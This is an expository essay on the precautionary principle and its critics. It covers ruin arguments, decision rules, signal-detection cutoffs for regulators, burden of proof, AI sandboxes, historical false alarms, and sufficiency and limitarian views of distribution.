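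Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, report a similar objection by Manson, who compares such rules to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that the possibility of eternal suffering was reason enough to believe in God. Critics answered that God might punish people who believe for that reason. Likewise, it is always possible that a precaution will itself cause a catastrophe in the long run. Turner and Hartzell add that requiring stronger evidence of a threat could address this objection, but if the standard is too high, the principle no longer applies under scientific uncertainty, the situation it was meant for.

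Another fix is to ignore risks below some small probability, as regulatory agencies often do. This leaves options to choose from, but the ignored risks can add up over many decisions. If officials ignore any risk of 1% or less, they can approve a hundred activities that each have a 1% chance of catastrophe.

### The argument from ruin

If each decision carries a probability *p* of ruin, and the decisions are independent, the probability of ruin after *n* of them is

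1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each exposure carries a 1% risk of ruin (*p*), 100 exposures (*n*) bring the total probability to about 63%. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) bases its version of precaution on this kind of accumulation. In its example, each exposure carries a risk of one in ten thousand. The probability of ruin is only about 1% after a hundred exposures, but it reaches about 63% after ten thousand and approaches certainty if people never stop.

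They define ruin as a loss that cannot be recovered, like that of a gambler who has lost his whole fortune and cannot keep playing. They conclude that policymakers should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable, because someone who survives one small risk of ruin will find the next just as reasonable, and enough of these risks make ruin almost certain. If an activity may cause such harm, its proponents should have to show with near-certainty that it is safe.

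The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the risk stays the same and that people keep taking it. If they learned enough each time to halve the risk, a hundred exposures starting at 1% would add up to only about 2%. A risk that people take only once is still 1%. That may be far too high when the possible loss is the end of humanity, but the argument for this has to rest on the size of the loss.

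Taleb and colleagues argue from the size of the loss. They measure harm by multiplying the amount of destruction by how long it lasts, so permanent destruction is infinitely bad. Any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite loss, gives an infinite expected loss, which no finite benefit can outweigh. However, this also makes a one-in-a-billion risk exactly as bad as a one-in-two risk, so anyone whose options all carry some risk of ruin cannot use it to rank them. It is also doubtful that the loss is infinite, since humanity would presumably not have lasted forever anyway. Taleb and colleagues reply to part of this by treating ordinary natural risks as practically zero, because life on Earth has survived trillions of small variations over three billion years.

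### Which harms can spread

Taleb and colleagues limit their principle to harm that can spread through a whole system and cause irreversible, widespread damage. They also look for *fat tails*, meaning that a single extreme event can outweigh all the others together. Wealth has fat tails because one person can own more than billions of poor people do combined, while body weight has thin tails because no adult weighs as much as ten average adults. Taleb and colleagues argue that connections between the parts of a system fatten the tails, as when banks became more dependent on one another before the crash of 2008. Scientists can study how connected a system is without estimating the probability of any particular disaster.

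Taleb and colleagues would not apply the precautionary principle to crossing the road, because one pedestrian's death does not cause other pedestrians to die. They also exclude vaccines and the limited use of antibiotics. They leave small amounts of nuclear power to ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because the harm could be large but would remain local, and scientists have studied it extensively. They would apply the principle to nuclear power in large quantities.

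They argue that the principle clearly applies to genetically modified crops. Modified plants can breed with wild ones, after which nobody can separate them, and the crops are in much of what people eat. In 2014, almost 90% of American corn and 94% of American soybeans were genetically modified. Farmers also grow the same crop over huge areas, so one hidden fault could affect a large part of the food supply. In traditional breeding, by contrast, a harmful variation tends to die out locally before it spreads far.

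According to Taleb and colleagues, defenders of genetically modified crops argue that farmers have altered plants for thousands of years, that potatoes and tomatoes spread through Europe without an environmental disaster, and that the World Health Organization has never found evidence of ill effects. Defenders also point to hunger and to "golden rice", which was engineered to supply a precursor of vitamin A. Taleb and colleagues reply that potatoes had gone through a long process of selection, and that finding no harm so far does not show that there is none. They blame hunger mainly on bad economic and agricultural policies, and note that the United States uses more than 40% of its corn to make ethanol.

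Their case is weakest in the step from spreading to ruin. A gene can spread irreversibly without doing harm, and if a new crop failed everywhere, the result would be terrible, but farmers might still be able to replant older varieties. Their best evidence concerns growing one crop over huge areas, which is also dangerous with conventional seed, as they partly concede. They would rightly answer that nobody can predict every effect in such a complex system, but the same applies to many other things that spread, so deciding which of them to ban still requires judging how plausible ruin is.

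### Does strong precaution forbid everything?

The best-known objection to strong precaution is that it can forbid every option, which Sunstein also worries is true of his own principle. Strong precaution, as Sunstein describes it, requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the costs are high. Regulation creates possible risks too, so such a principle would paralyse the regulator.

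Sunstein's objection works against the principle as he describes it, but the economist Alan Randall replies that hardly anyone holds that principle, because most versions require a serious threat. Randall adds that Sunstein tacitly assumes that the risks of acting and not acting are about equal, and in the European Environment Agency's histories they usually were not. The philosopher Daniel Steel reviewed cases that critics cite as excessive precaution and found that many involved no regulation at all. In the rest, the regulation was mostly limited and fairly easy to reverse, such as an American warning label on products containing saccharin.

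Taleb and colleagues avoid paralysis by applying the principle only to risks of ruin and preferring to remove a cause of danger rather than add a remedy. They would stop producing a dangerous chemical rather than release another to neutralise it, because a new intervention can have unforeseen effects. But removing something can also be dangerous if people depend on it.

Some cases remain in which both options pose a serious threat. Turner and Hartzell point out that the Wingspread Statement protects both human health and the environment, and that modified crops might help one while harming the other. Someone then has to rank health against the environment or compare the size of the threats. Steel's version of the principle includes a consistency requirement, which rules out any precaution that the principle itself would forbid. This prevents contradictory advice, but the decision-maker may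 have to weaken the principle until it recommends something.

### Peterson's proof

In 2006 Peterson argued that no reasonable version of the precautionary principle can serve as a rule for choosing. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets out the argument and tries to answer it. Peterson calls outcomes beyond a certain level of badness "fatal", and he uses rough likelihoods such as "not very likely" in place of numbers. His more general theorem combines four requirements:

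- **Precaution:** if one option is sufficiently more likely than another to have a fatal outcome, people should prefer the other, provided that the two fatal outcomes are equally bad and neither is negligibly unlikely.
- **Trade-offs:** if a non-fatal outcome becomes more likely at the expense of a better one, some non-negligible fall in the likelihood of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for it.
- **Dominance:** if one option does at least as well as another in every possible state of the world, people should not prefer the other.
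- **Order:** people can rank all the options consistently.

Peterson proved that the four conditions cannot all be true, and he concluded that people should drop precaution. The main conflict is between precaution and trade-offs, and Boyer-Kassem illustrates it with two gambles.

| Result | +10 | +5 | −5 | −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Second gamble | 15% | 35% | 35% | 15% |

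The best and worst results are both less likely in the second gamble. Both gambles average zero, so these changes balance and the gambles are equally good. If −10 is fatal and −5 is not, the first gamble is considerably more likely to be fatal, so precaution requires people to prefer the second. But they can't prefer it and also regard the two as equally good.

Boyer-Kassem objects that Peterson's proof works only if people can list the possible outcomes, so it would not apply to cases of ignorance, such as CFCs before 1974, where many writers think precaution matters most. He also rejects the requirement about trade-offs, because the idea behind precaution, in Peterson's words, is that some outcomes "ought to be avoided (if possible) even if the potential benefit" is enormous. Anyone who believes this already denies that ordinary benefits can make up for a greater chance of catastrophe.

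His other objection is that Peterson's version of precaution compares only the most probable fatal outcome of each option. For example, a leaking nuclear plant might have two possible repair plans. One would kill the repair team in one scenario, with a probability of 10%. The other would kill them in eight different scenarios, each with a probability of about 5%. Peterson's version compares 10% with 5% and recommends the second plan, although it is about four times as likely to kill the team.

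Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, repairs the proof. His version drops dominance and order, and allows for outcomes that people cannot compare. It applies only to options with one catastrophic outcome each, so the example of the leak no longer matters. Instead of exact trade-offs, it assumes only that, for at least one pair of options with the same possible outcomes, it is acceptable to choose the one that is sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe. This weaker assumption is still inconsistent with precaution. Stewart also doubts that precaution has any interesting use under ignorance unless people can specify at least some of the relevant outcomes.

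Boyer-Kassem is right that the contradiction is unsurprising, because it is almost explicit in the premises. A defender of precaution can escape it by saying that a sufficiently greater chance of catastrophe is never acceptable, whatever the benefits. But Stewart shows that the defender must allow no exceptions, which is hard to defend if the extra chance is small and the benefit is, say, a cure for malaria.

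Stewart suggests using the two kinds of reasoning one after the other. Decision-makers would start with a range of reasonable probabilities and keep every option that has the highest average value on at least one of them. They would then apply a more cautious rule to the remaining options. In Hansson's lake example, adding iron has the higher average value if its probability of saving the lake is above 5/12, or about 42%. If reasonable estimates range from 30% to 50%, both options remain, and maximin then selects doing nothing. If every estimate is above 42%, only adding iron remains, and maximin has no effect.

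### Does expected utility already do the work?

Under expected utility theory, people multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, add up the results and choose the option with the highest total. This already allows for caution. Losing one's last €10,000 is much worse than losing €10,000 out of a million, so large losses count for more than their size in money. In a 1975 reply to Rawls, the economist John Harsanyi argued that maximin was not rational and preferred expected utility.

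In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Climate Change Policy?*, Bognar (2011) makes a similar case against Gardiner. If people have no probabilities, they can treat all outcomes as equally likely and maximise expected utility. Bognar argues that this method gives the same answers as Gardiner's principle when Gardiner's conditions hold, and also gives answers when they do not, which would make the precautionary principle redundant.

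But the answers can depend on how people divide up the possibilities. If the three opinions about the lake are equally likely, adding iron is worth −9 on average and doing nothing −8, so the authorities should do nothing. They could instead start with two possibilities, that iron makes the difference or that it does not, and give each a probability of one half. If they then split the second half equally between recovery and death, adding iron is worth −8 and doing nothing −9, so they should add the iron, even though they know no more about the lake than before.

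Hansson calls treating real uncertainty like a casino game the "tuxedo fallacy", because it gives people an illusion of control. Defenders of precaution argue that expected utility allows caution but does not ensure it. Officials often ignore small probabilities of catastrophe and give too much weight to immediate costs. A separate precautionary principle might correct these habits, even if someone who could calculate expected utility perfectly would not need it.

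Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, proposes a rule between maximin and expected utility. People may reasonably give extra weight to worse outcomes, as long as better ones still get some weight. For example, a cautious person might square the probability of doing better than the worst case, so that a 50% chance of a gain counts as 25%.

In the crop example, someone who maximises expected utility would choose the safer variety A only if the probability of good weather were below one in nine. Buchak's cautious person would choose it if the probability were below one in three, and someone who uses maximin would choose it whatever the probability.

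Buchak argues that governments setting climate policy do not know how cautious future people will be, and should presume that those people will be as cautious as a reasonable person can be. Governments should therefore accept very costly limits on emissions even if the chance of disaster is fairly small, though not at any price. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that this kind of caution supports the precautionary principle better than a dislike of unknown probabilities does. But a regulator cannot use Buchak's rule without at least a rough estimate of the probabilities.

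## Precaution as a standard of evidence

Maximin and its rivals are rules for choosing among options whose outcomes people can already list. Precaution can also apply earlier, as a rule about how much evidence of harm officials need before they act and who must supply it. The minister of 1974 needed to know when the evidence against CFCs was good enough to act on. He could decide what to do about a gas known to destroy the ozone layer without a theory of choice.

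### Acting on a fear without believing it

The German philosopher Hans Jonas recommended a "heuristic of fear", which gives pessimistic forecasts more weight than optimistic ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy tentatively traces to him the idea that evidence of serious, irreversible harm should count for more than evidence of safety.

Harris and Holm objected in 2002 that weighing evidence this way distorts people's beliefs. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a new solvent causes cancer. She reads ten equally good studies, five alarming and five reassuring, each of which should double or halve the odds. If she weighs them evenly, they cancel out and she stays at 10%. If she counts every alarming study twice, she ends up at 78%. After twenty evenly divided studies, she is 99% sure that the solvent causes cancer, even though the evidence is still balanced. Harris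 and Holm feared that such habits would hold back science and eventually do more harm than good.

The philosopher Stephen John replies that scientists want the truth, while regulators want to prevent harm. Martin Peterson rejects precaution as a rule for choosing what to do but accepts a version of it for forming beliefs. He thinks decision-makers, though not scientists, should try to form beliefs that are likely to protect people's health, even if those beliefs are less likely to be true.

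Peterson's version still requires officials to deceive themselves a little, which seems unnecessary. The official can keep believing that the chance of cancer is 10% and weigh how bad each mistake would be. If missing a real harm is 100 times as bad as keeping a safe solvent off the market, then keeping the solvent off the market is the better choice whenever the chance of harm is above 1 in 101. At 10%, she can therefore do so while still thinking the solvent is probably harmless.

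Toxicologists already work this way when they set an acceptable dose for humans. They take a dose that seemed acceptable in animal experiments and divide it, usually by 100. If rats tolerate 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the limit for people is 0.5. The factor allows for not knowing how much people and rats differ, so using it doesn't require believing that people are 100 times as sensitive. Toxicologists can replace it once they have better information about a particular substance.

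Acting as if a substance were harmful does not require scientists to change their beliefs, but values still enter their work. Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* discusses the argument from inductive risk, according to which how much evidence is enough depends partly on how serious each kind of mistake would be. The most common objection is that this confuses accepting a hypothesis with acting on it. On that view, a toxicologist could report a 10% chance of harm and let the regulator decide. But scientists often report only whether they found a significant effect, and someone has to choose how strict that test is. By convention, many fields accept a 5% chance of reporting an effect when none exists. This limits false positives, but it does not limit how many real harms the test misses.

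### Fitting the evidence to the measure

Steel's account begins with the idea in Principle 15 that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction. He calls this a meta-principle because it bars officials from using decision rules that scientific doubt can paralyse. The meta-principle isn't enough to decide whether to allow 50, 10 or 5 parts per billion of arsenic in drinking water, so officials also have to specify a harm condition, a knowledge condition and a precautionary measure.

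His consistency test requires that the principle justifying the measure not also forbid it. *Efficiency* means preferring the cheapest measure that passes. Officials would set a safety target and define harm as missing it, then look for the least demanding knowledge condition that leads to consistent recommendations.

Suppose regulators want to replace a pesticide that may be killing bees with a newer one. If the mere possibility of harm is enough to justify a ban, they must ban the old pesticide but also reject the new one, which might kill bees too. So they raise the knowledge condition, the evidence of harm needed to apply the principle, and require field trials showing that a pesticide kills bees. If only the old pesticide has killed bees in trials, the principle supports the switch without also forbidding it. If spraying the old pesticide at night would meet the safety target just as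 well for less money, night spraying would be the more efficient choice.

Steel uses the consistency requirement to answer the objection that strong precaution forbids everything. He argues that a fixed minimum of evidence would not be enough, because the evidence for a measure's side effects might meet it too. Consistency also limits what people can justify as precaution. Steel writes that if no version of the principle can consistently recommend a preemptive war, then precaution cannot justify one, and he mentions the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

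The bee example also shows a weakness of consistency. The new pesticide may have a clean record only because nobody has tested it, and a consistent standard would then favor it for lack of evidence. Officials would probably also need to require comparable trials for both products.

Randall's version also has three adjustable parts: evidence, threat and remedy. If the evidence is stronger than some level E and the threat is worse than some level T, society should use a remedy more potent than some level R. A threat is a chance of harm, so its seriousness depends on both the size of the harm and its likelihood. Evidence can be strong even when the threat is small, as with a one-in-a-million risk that doctors have measured precisely.

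Randall adds that a remedy should produce knowledge as well as protection. The more likely people are to learn from a remedy, the less evidence they need before using it, and the smaller the threat that can justify it. For example, closing half the fishing grounds along a coast protects some of the fish and shows whether stocks recover faster there than in the other half. Closing all of them would protect more fish but leave no open grounds for comparison. Randall would weigh precaution against other moral, economic and legal considerations in such decisions.

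### Where to set the cutoff

In an unrefereed working paper, Kaivanto offers a formula for how much evidence is enough, which neither Steel nor Randall does. The paper borrows from signal detection theory, the study of how to tell a signal from noise when mistakes have serious consequences.

In his model, a regulator tests a technology and gets a score. Harmful technologies score higher on average, but the scores overlap. Wherever she sets the cutoff for stopping a technology, she will raise some false alarms and miss some harms. The overlap depends on *d′*, the distance between the average scores of safe and harmful technologies, measured in standard deviations. When *d′* is 0, the test is no better than chance.

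The regulator wants the lowest expected cost. Let *p* be the prior probability of harm, *M* the cost of a missed harm and *F* the cost of a false alarm, each compared with making the right decision. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width and safe technologies score 0 on average, her best cutoff is

*x* = *d′*/2 + (1/*d′*) × ln[(1 − *p*)*F* / (*pM*)].

As harm becomes more likely or more serious, the cutoff falls and she stops more technologies. Suppose the prior probability of harm is 10% and a missed harm is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. The term in square brackets is then 0.9 × 1 divided by 0.1 × 100, or 0.09, so she should allow a technology only if a safe technology is at least 11 times as likely as a harmful one to produce its score.

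With a weak test (*d′* = 1), even safe technologies rarely score below the cutoff of −1.9, so she stops about 97% of them. With a strong test (*d′* = 3), the cutoff is 0.7 and she stops about 24% of safe technologies. The table shows rounded averages for 1,000 technologies, of which 100 are harmful, with losses in units of one false alarm.

| | Safe ones stopped | Harmful ones allowed | Total cost |
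|---|---|---|---|
| Stop everything without testing | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| Weak test, best cutoff | 875 | 0.2 | 893 |
| Strong test, best cutoff | 219 | 1.1 | 325 |
| Weak test, 5% convention | 45 | 74 | 7,450 |

The weak test is hardly worth doing, because the regulator stops nearly everything anyway. The strong test lets slightly more harmful technologies through but avoids blocking hundreds of safe ones. By far the worst policy is to use a weak test and act only when the result is significant at the conventional 5% level. Kaivanto calls the precautionary principle a "patch" for the mismatch between scientists' fixed standard of proof and the trade-offs policymakers face. He thinks nobody would need the principle if everyone worked directly with probabilities and costs. Bognar holds a similar view.

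The result depends heavily on the prior. With the weak test, a regulator who puts the chance of harm at 1% rather than 10% should stop only 31% of safe technologies, and she will miss about 30% of harmful ones. Under uncertainty in the technical sense, nobody has a reliable prior to give her. Kaivanto concedes that interest groups will also fight over the costs.

### Stop, go and wait

Sometimes wrongly allowing a technology would be so much worse than wrongly stopping it that the regulator would stop it after practically any test result. Kaivanto calls this a red light and argues that she should then act without waiting for better science. A green light is the opposite case, in which she would allow the technology after practically any result. In the amber zone between them, she should "wait and monitor".

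The size of the zones depends on what "practically any" means. If it means all but 0.4% of results, which is close to the tolerance in Kaivanto's illustrations, the weak test gives a red light only when a missed harm is more than about 210 times as bad as a false alarm (again with a prior of 10%). It gives a green light when a false alarm is more than 2.6 times as bad as a missed harm. The example with a ratio of 100 is therefore still amber, even though its policy stops 97% of safe technologies. With the strong test, a red light requires a missed harm to be more than two million times as bad as a false alarm.

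Better tests widen the amber zone, so more depends on the evidence. If a test is useless, the amber zone disappears. Everyone who thinks a missed harm is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm will want a ban, and everyone else will want no restrictions. Kaivanto expects the same split over AI if people stop trusting scientists, because a test is useless if nobody believes it.

The costs also depend on the measure. A needless warning label costs much less than a needless ban, so the evidence may justify a label before it justifies a ban. Kaivanto counts a measure's side effects among its costs, including the warming effect of the gases that replaced CFCs. He would then use ordinary cost-benefit analysis to compare the measures that the evidence justifies and choose the one with the highest net benefit. But if people regard a harm as infinitely bad, the cutoff falls without limit and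 no test result can clear the technology. Kaivanto therefore applies his model only to weak versions of precaution, in which every cost is finite.

### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines who must supply evidence before an activity may go ahead or be stopped, and how strong that evidence must be. Critics often assume that precaution would require companies to prove their products perfectly safe, which would end most innovation.

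A few advocates ask for proof that an activity is harmless. In 2002 the environmentalist Brent Blackwelder described a principle that forbids an activity "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur". Kaivanto points out that this is stricter than proof beyond reasonable doubt, which he takes to mean a probability above 99% but below 100%. Few products could meet such a standard. Hansen and Tickner report in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans.

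The more common proposal is to require companies to meet some threshold of evidence for safety, instead of requiring their opponents to meet one for harm. The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri would divide the burden, so that opponents would have to offer at least some evidence of serious or irreversible harm and companies would have to supply certain information about a product to get approval.

Arcuri also points out that the burden of proof affects how much anyone learns about a product's risks. If a product is legal until somebody proves it harmful, the manufacturer may prefer not to investigate. Kaivanto's model shows how strong this incentive can be. When the regulator acts only on results that meet the 5% convention, a harmful product gets through 74% of the time with the weak test but only 9% with the strong one, so its manufacturer does better if the science stays poor. When she uses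 the precautionary cutoff, a safe product has a 3% chance of approval with the weak test and a 76% chance with the strong one, so its manufacturer should be glad to pay for better science.

Putting the burden of proof on companies has drawbacks too. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar (2023), in *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle*, mention cases in which people used precaution to get rid of competitors who could not afford the procedures for showing their products were harmless. They also note that the burden of proof is only one of several things that make a principle strong or weak. A law that required companies to run one cheap test and label any product that failed would put the burden on them without being very strict.

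### The innovation principle

In 2013 the European Risk Forum, an industry group, wrote to the presidents of three European Union institutions to propose an "innovation principle", under which officials would assess and address the impact on innovation whenever they considered a policy or regulation. According to the OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition*, the innovation principle, unlike the precautionary principle, has no legal basis, but the European Commission treats it as a tool for designing legislation.

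On a modest reading, the innovation principle only requires officials to count everything society loses when they stop a safe technology. Kaivanto argues that this is compatible with weak precaution, because both require an honest estimate of the losses from each mistake. A regulator can apply both principles with the same formula, which can block one technology and permit another.

Stronger versions put the burden of proof back on the critics of a technology. In 2019 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, argued that speculative concerns about AI should not hold back concrete benefits. It drew on the writer Adam Thierer's idea of "permissionless innovation", under which people may try new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that they will do serious harm, and society can deal with any problems later. This is sensible advice for problems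 that people can fix later, which by definition do not include irreversible harms.

Fuller and Lipinska go further and treat promoting innovation as a moral duty, because they believe humanity thrives only by innovating. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar reply that people may innovate, but it doesn't follow that they ought to. They do accept the criticism that putting safety ahead of gains is not the only rational way to face a risk.

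The OECD illustrates the conflict with a regulator who has to approve the first steam engine but already knows modern science. She might ban it because of global warming, and people would lose the prosperity and political freedoms that industry helped bring. The OECD suggests that she could instead approve the engine subject to regular reviews, or start with small pilots. The example is a slightly unfair test of precaution, since she would face a well-understood danger rather than an uncertain one. But it shows how much people can lose from a false alarm when a technology has uses that nobody can yet imagine.

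The European Environment Agency argues that the speed of modern innovation strengthens the case for acting on weaker evidence. By the time scientists have clear evidence of harm, companies may have changed the technology and can claim that the new version is safe.

### Test environments for AI

Small pilots resemble the regulatory sandboxes that Kaivanto recommends for many uses of AI. A sandbox's limited length and scale reduce the damage a harmful product can do, which helps keep the decision out of the red zone. The regulator also learns more about the product during the trial, which raises *d′* and improves her estimates of the costs. In 2024, Britain's medicines regulator opened a sandbox for AI medical devices intended for the National Health Service. The European Union's AI Act, as passed in 2024, set August 2026 as the deadline for every member state to have an AI sandbox.

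But a smaller trial also has smaller benefits. If a trial on 1% of patients carries 1% of the harm and 1% of the benefit, the ratio between the two mistakes stays the same. The trial improves the ratio only if harm shrinks faster than benefit, for instance because doctors can treat a few injured patients but not thousands. A small trial helps much less when the harm can spread, as with the beetles that might escape from the island.

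The same formula explains why Kaivanto does not recommend sandboxes for general-purpose foundation models. Someone testing an AI tool that reads X-rays can list the likely mistakes and how much harm each would cause. Nobody can do this for a system that writes text, makes phone calls and carries out tasks on the internet. People may misuse it by accident or for crime, and may combine it with other tools in ways the developer never considered. People can also run some of these models on their own computers, so the models spread easily across borders. Without a list of possible measures and the losses from getting each one wrong, the regulator can't calculate a cutoff.

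He concludes only that if sandboxes can work for general-purpose models, the reasons must come from some other theory. Supervised trials might still teach regulators something useful about these models. Because the missing costs would affect any decision about such a model, his formula also cannot justify banning or releasing it.

### False alarms on record

Historical cases can help show how often regulators miss real harms and how often they respond to false alarms. In 2001, the European Environment Agency published fourteen case histories on hazards such as radiation, asbestos and CFCs, all of them missed harms. The editors had invited industry representatives to submit examples of false alarms but received no suitable ones. Hansen and Tickner therefore searched for false alarms for the 2013 sequel.

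*Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) examined 88 alleged false alarms and found that only four were genuine. The cases came from a literature search and interviews with experts, and most originated in a handful of books and websites that criticised health scares. A case counted as a false alarm only if a government had regulated a suspected risk and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the activity did not pose that risk. To check each case, the researchers consulted reviews by international bodies, then reviews by national agencies, and finally scientific journals.

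| What they found | Number of cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | About a third | Acid rain, which damaged mountain forests in the eastern United States |
| The science was unsettled | About a third | Long-term use of mobile phones |
| Nobody regulated it | Some of the rest | The measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism |
| Critics ignored other risks | Some of the rest | Nuclear power, where critics left out radioactive waste |
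| The remedy had risks of its own | Some of the rest | Nitrites in bacon, which can form carcinogens but prevent botulism |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease |

The swine flu case was the most harmful of the four. In early 1976, twelve soldiers at an American army base fell ill with a virus similar to that of the 1918 pandemic, and one died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. One adviser suggested producing the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic, but the committee never properly discussed this. The epidemic never came, but about 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended the programme after reports of a rare neurological disease among those vaccinated. By mid-December, the authorities knew of 107 cases of the disease, including six deaths.

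Hansen and Tickner do not think the decision was obviously wrong, given what scientists knew and how many people a pandemic might have killed. This seems fair, since even the best possible cutoff will produce some false alarms. But storing the vaccine would have kept both choices open, though some officials feared they could not distribute it fast enough once people fell ill.

The other false alarms did less harm. Saccharin caused bladder cancer in rats, but most scientists later concluded that the mechanism does not apply to humans. In the meantime, the sweetener stayed on sale with a warning label. American regulators were slow to approve irradiated food, but factories could also make food safer through better hygiene. The maize case was a decision to plant extra maize in 1971 because officials expected a disease that turned out to be mild that year. Like the flu vaccinations, it was a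 government programme, not a restriction on a product, so only two of the four false alarms are the kind critics of precaution usually complain about.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare, and that fear of them is no reason to avoid precaution. A sceptic could reply that this conclusion depends on how they and the European Environment Agency selected their cases. The agency's first volume contained only missed harms, as the agency acknowledged in the sequel. The 88 cases are a list of complaints rather than a random sample of regulations, so four out of 88 is not an error rate. The definition of a false alarm also excludes many harmful mistakes, such as strict rules against a real but tiny risk, or a scare that, without any government involvement, leads parents to refuse a vaccine.

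Missed harms are also easier to discover than false alarms. Researchers can count the people a product has injured, but few have any reason to prove that a product was safe after a government has banned it. Those who tried would need high confidence that it caused no harm, and in about a third of the 88 cases the evidence was too weak to determine whether there was harm.

The count is informative because critics of regulation supplied most of the list, and presumably chose what they thought were their best examples. Few of these survived, which is good evidence that many famous complaints about overregulation were wrong, but much weaker evidence about what would happen under stricter rules. The case histories come mostly from governments that waited for strong proof of harm. Such governments will naturally miss many harms and raise few false alarms. In the numerical example, a regulator who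 used a weak test and followed the 5% convention would stop 45 safe technologies and miss 74 harmful ones. If she saw those figures and switched to the precautionary cutoff, she would miss almost no harms but stop 875 safe technologies.

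## What counts as enough, and as too much

When a regulator stops 875 safe technologies, the people who would have used them lose the benefits. The cutoff formula includes this loss as the harm from a false alarm but gives no way to judge how bad the loss is, which depends partly on whether those people already had enough.

In 1987 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that what matters morally is that each person has enough, and that equality has no importance of its own. He imagined ten people who each need five units of a resource to survive, when only forty units exist. If they share equally, each gets four units and they all die, but eight of them can live if those eight get five units each.

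The philosopher Paula Casal later separated two claims in views like Frankfurt's. The *positive thesis* is that it is important for people to have enough. The *negative thesis* is that once everyone has enough, it no longer matters how the rest is distributed. Casal accepts the positive thesis but rejects the negative one. According to Gough, she argues that it is hard to find a threshold low enough to make the positive thesis plausible and high enough to do the same for the negative thesis.

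If "enough" means food and shelter, almost everyone would agree that people should have it, but it seems odd not to care that a cleaner can barely afford a dentist while her employer owns three yachts. If "enough" means a comfortable and secure life, the gap between comfort and luxury matters less, but it is much harder to believe that everyone has an urgent claim to that much. According to *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?* (2007), Casal concludes that sufficiency can supplement principles of equality and priority (extra weight for people who are worse off) but cannot replace them.

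Timmer (2021) describes a milder option for later defenders of sufficiency, the *shift thesis*. It holds that there are still reasons to give people more once they have enough, but that those reasons change.

### Why a floor does not give a ceiling

Suppose twenty households share a spring that refills at 100 buckets a day. Each household needs at least three buckets a day for drinking, cooking and washing, so meeting this minimum for everyone takes 60 and leaves 40. Every household could take five, or one could take 43 and fill a swimming pool, provided the other nineteen stay at three.

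The positive thesis permits both arrangements, since nobody falls below the floor. The negative thesis implies that neither is better, so someone who objects to the swimming pool needs a further reason.

*How the Sufficiency Minimum Becomes a Social Maximum* (2024) argues that a minimum can accidentally become a maximum. Some sufficientarians, people who think everyone should have enough, give no weight to small benefits above the threshold when the alternative is to help someone below it. But some rare diseases and accidents will always be hard to prevent, so a society that followed this rule would have to spend everything it could spare on harder and harder cases. At the spring, one villager with a disease whose treatment uses 40 buckets a day would keep everyone else at three.

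This seems a better reason to doubt strict priority than to accept a ceiling. Under the shift thesis, a fourth bucket for a healthy household still counts for something, so at some point the villagers could stop adding to the treatment. The accidental ceiling would also disappear if everyone were well, even if one household then took all 40 spare buckets.

### Arguments for an upper limit

The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns defends *limitarianism*, the view that nobody should have more than a certain amount of valuable goods, especially income and wealth. One of her reasons is that very rich people can use their money to gain power over democratic decisions, which undermines political equality. Another is that their surplus could pay for urgent unmet needs, such as those of people in extreme poverty. She later counted collective problems such as climate change among these needs.

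Gough thinks climate change deserves a separate argument, because the luxury consumption of the rich directly harms other people. In Britain, for example, the average adult in the top tenth of earners uses more energy for flying than the average person in the bottom fifth uses for everything.

These reasons support limits on different things. A billionaire who lives in a small flat and never flies may do little ecological damage, but he can still pay for a newspaper that supports his candidate. A limit on his emissions would not reduce his political power. A family with no political influence can still do ecological damage by heating a very large house.

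*Consumption Corridors* (Fuchs, Sahakian and colleagues, 2021) defines a consumption corridor as the space between a minimum that lets everyone live a good life and a maximum that stops people from consuming so much that others cannot reach that minimum. People may choose freely within the corridor, and citizens revise its limits as technology, ecological conditions and values change.

In the spring example, that does not settle how high the maximum should be. If *k* households take as much as they can while the rest stay at three, each of the *k* can take 3 + 40/*k* buckets.

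| Households taking the maximum | Most that each can take |
|---|---|
| 1 | 43 |
| 2 | 23 |
| 5 | 11 |
| 10 | 7 |
| 20 | 5 |

Gough's answer corresponds to the last row. By his test of whether everyone could have as much, luxury begins with the sixth bucket. An advantage of this test is that nobody is allowed an amount that would be harmful if everyone else took it too.

Gough's test can be too strict. A fire brigade could not answer calls from every house in town on the same afternoon, but calling it is not a luxury. If fifteen households want only three buckets each, another household can take six without harming anyone. The test is more convincing when people use little because they are poor. Much of the world's population has never flown, and it would be a mistake to treat their unused share of flights as available to others.

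The political scientist Thomas Princen starts from activities rather than people's shares. As one does more of something, he writes, "there can be enough and there can be too much". Bärnthaler (2024), in *Inequalities and distribution*, uses Princen's work to explain why efficiency is no substitute for judging what is enough or too much. Loggers can use efficient methods to spare trees or to get the last bit of fibre out of a forest, so the methods' efficiency is no reason to prefer either aim.

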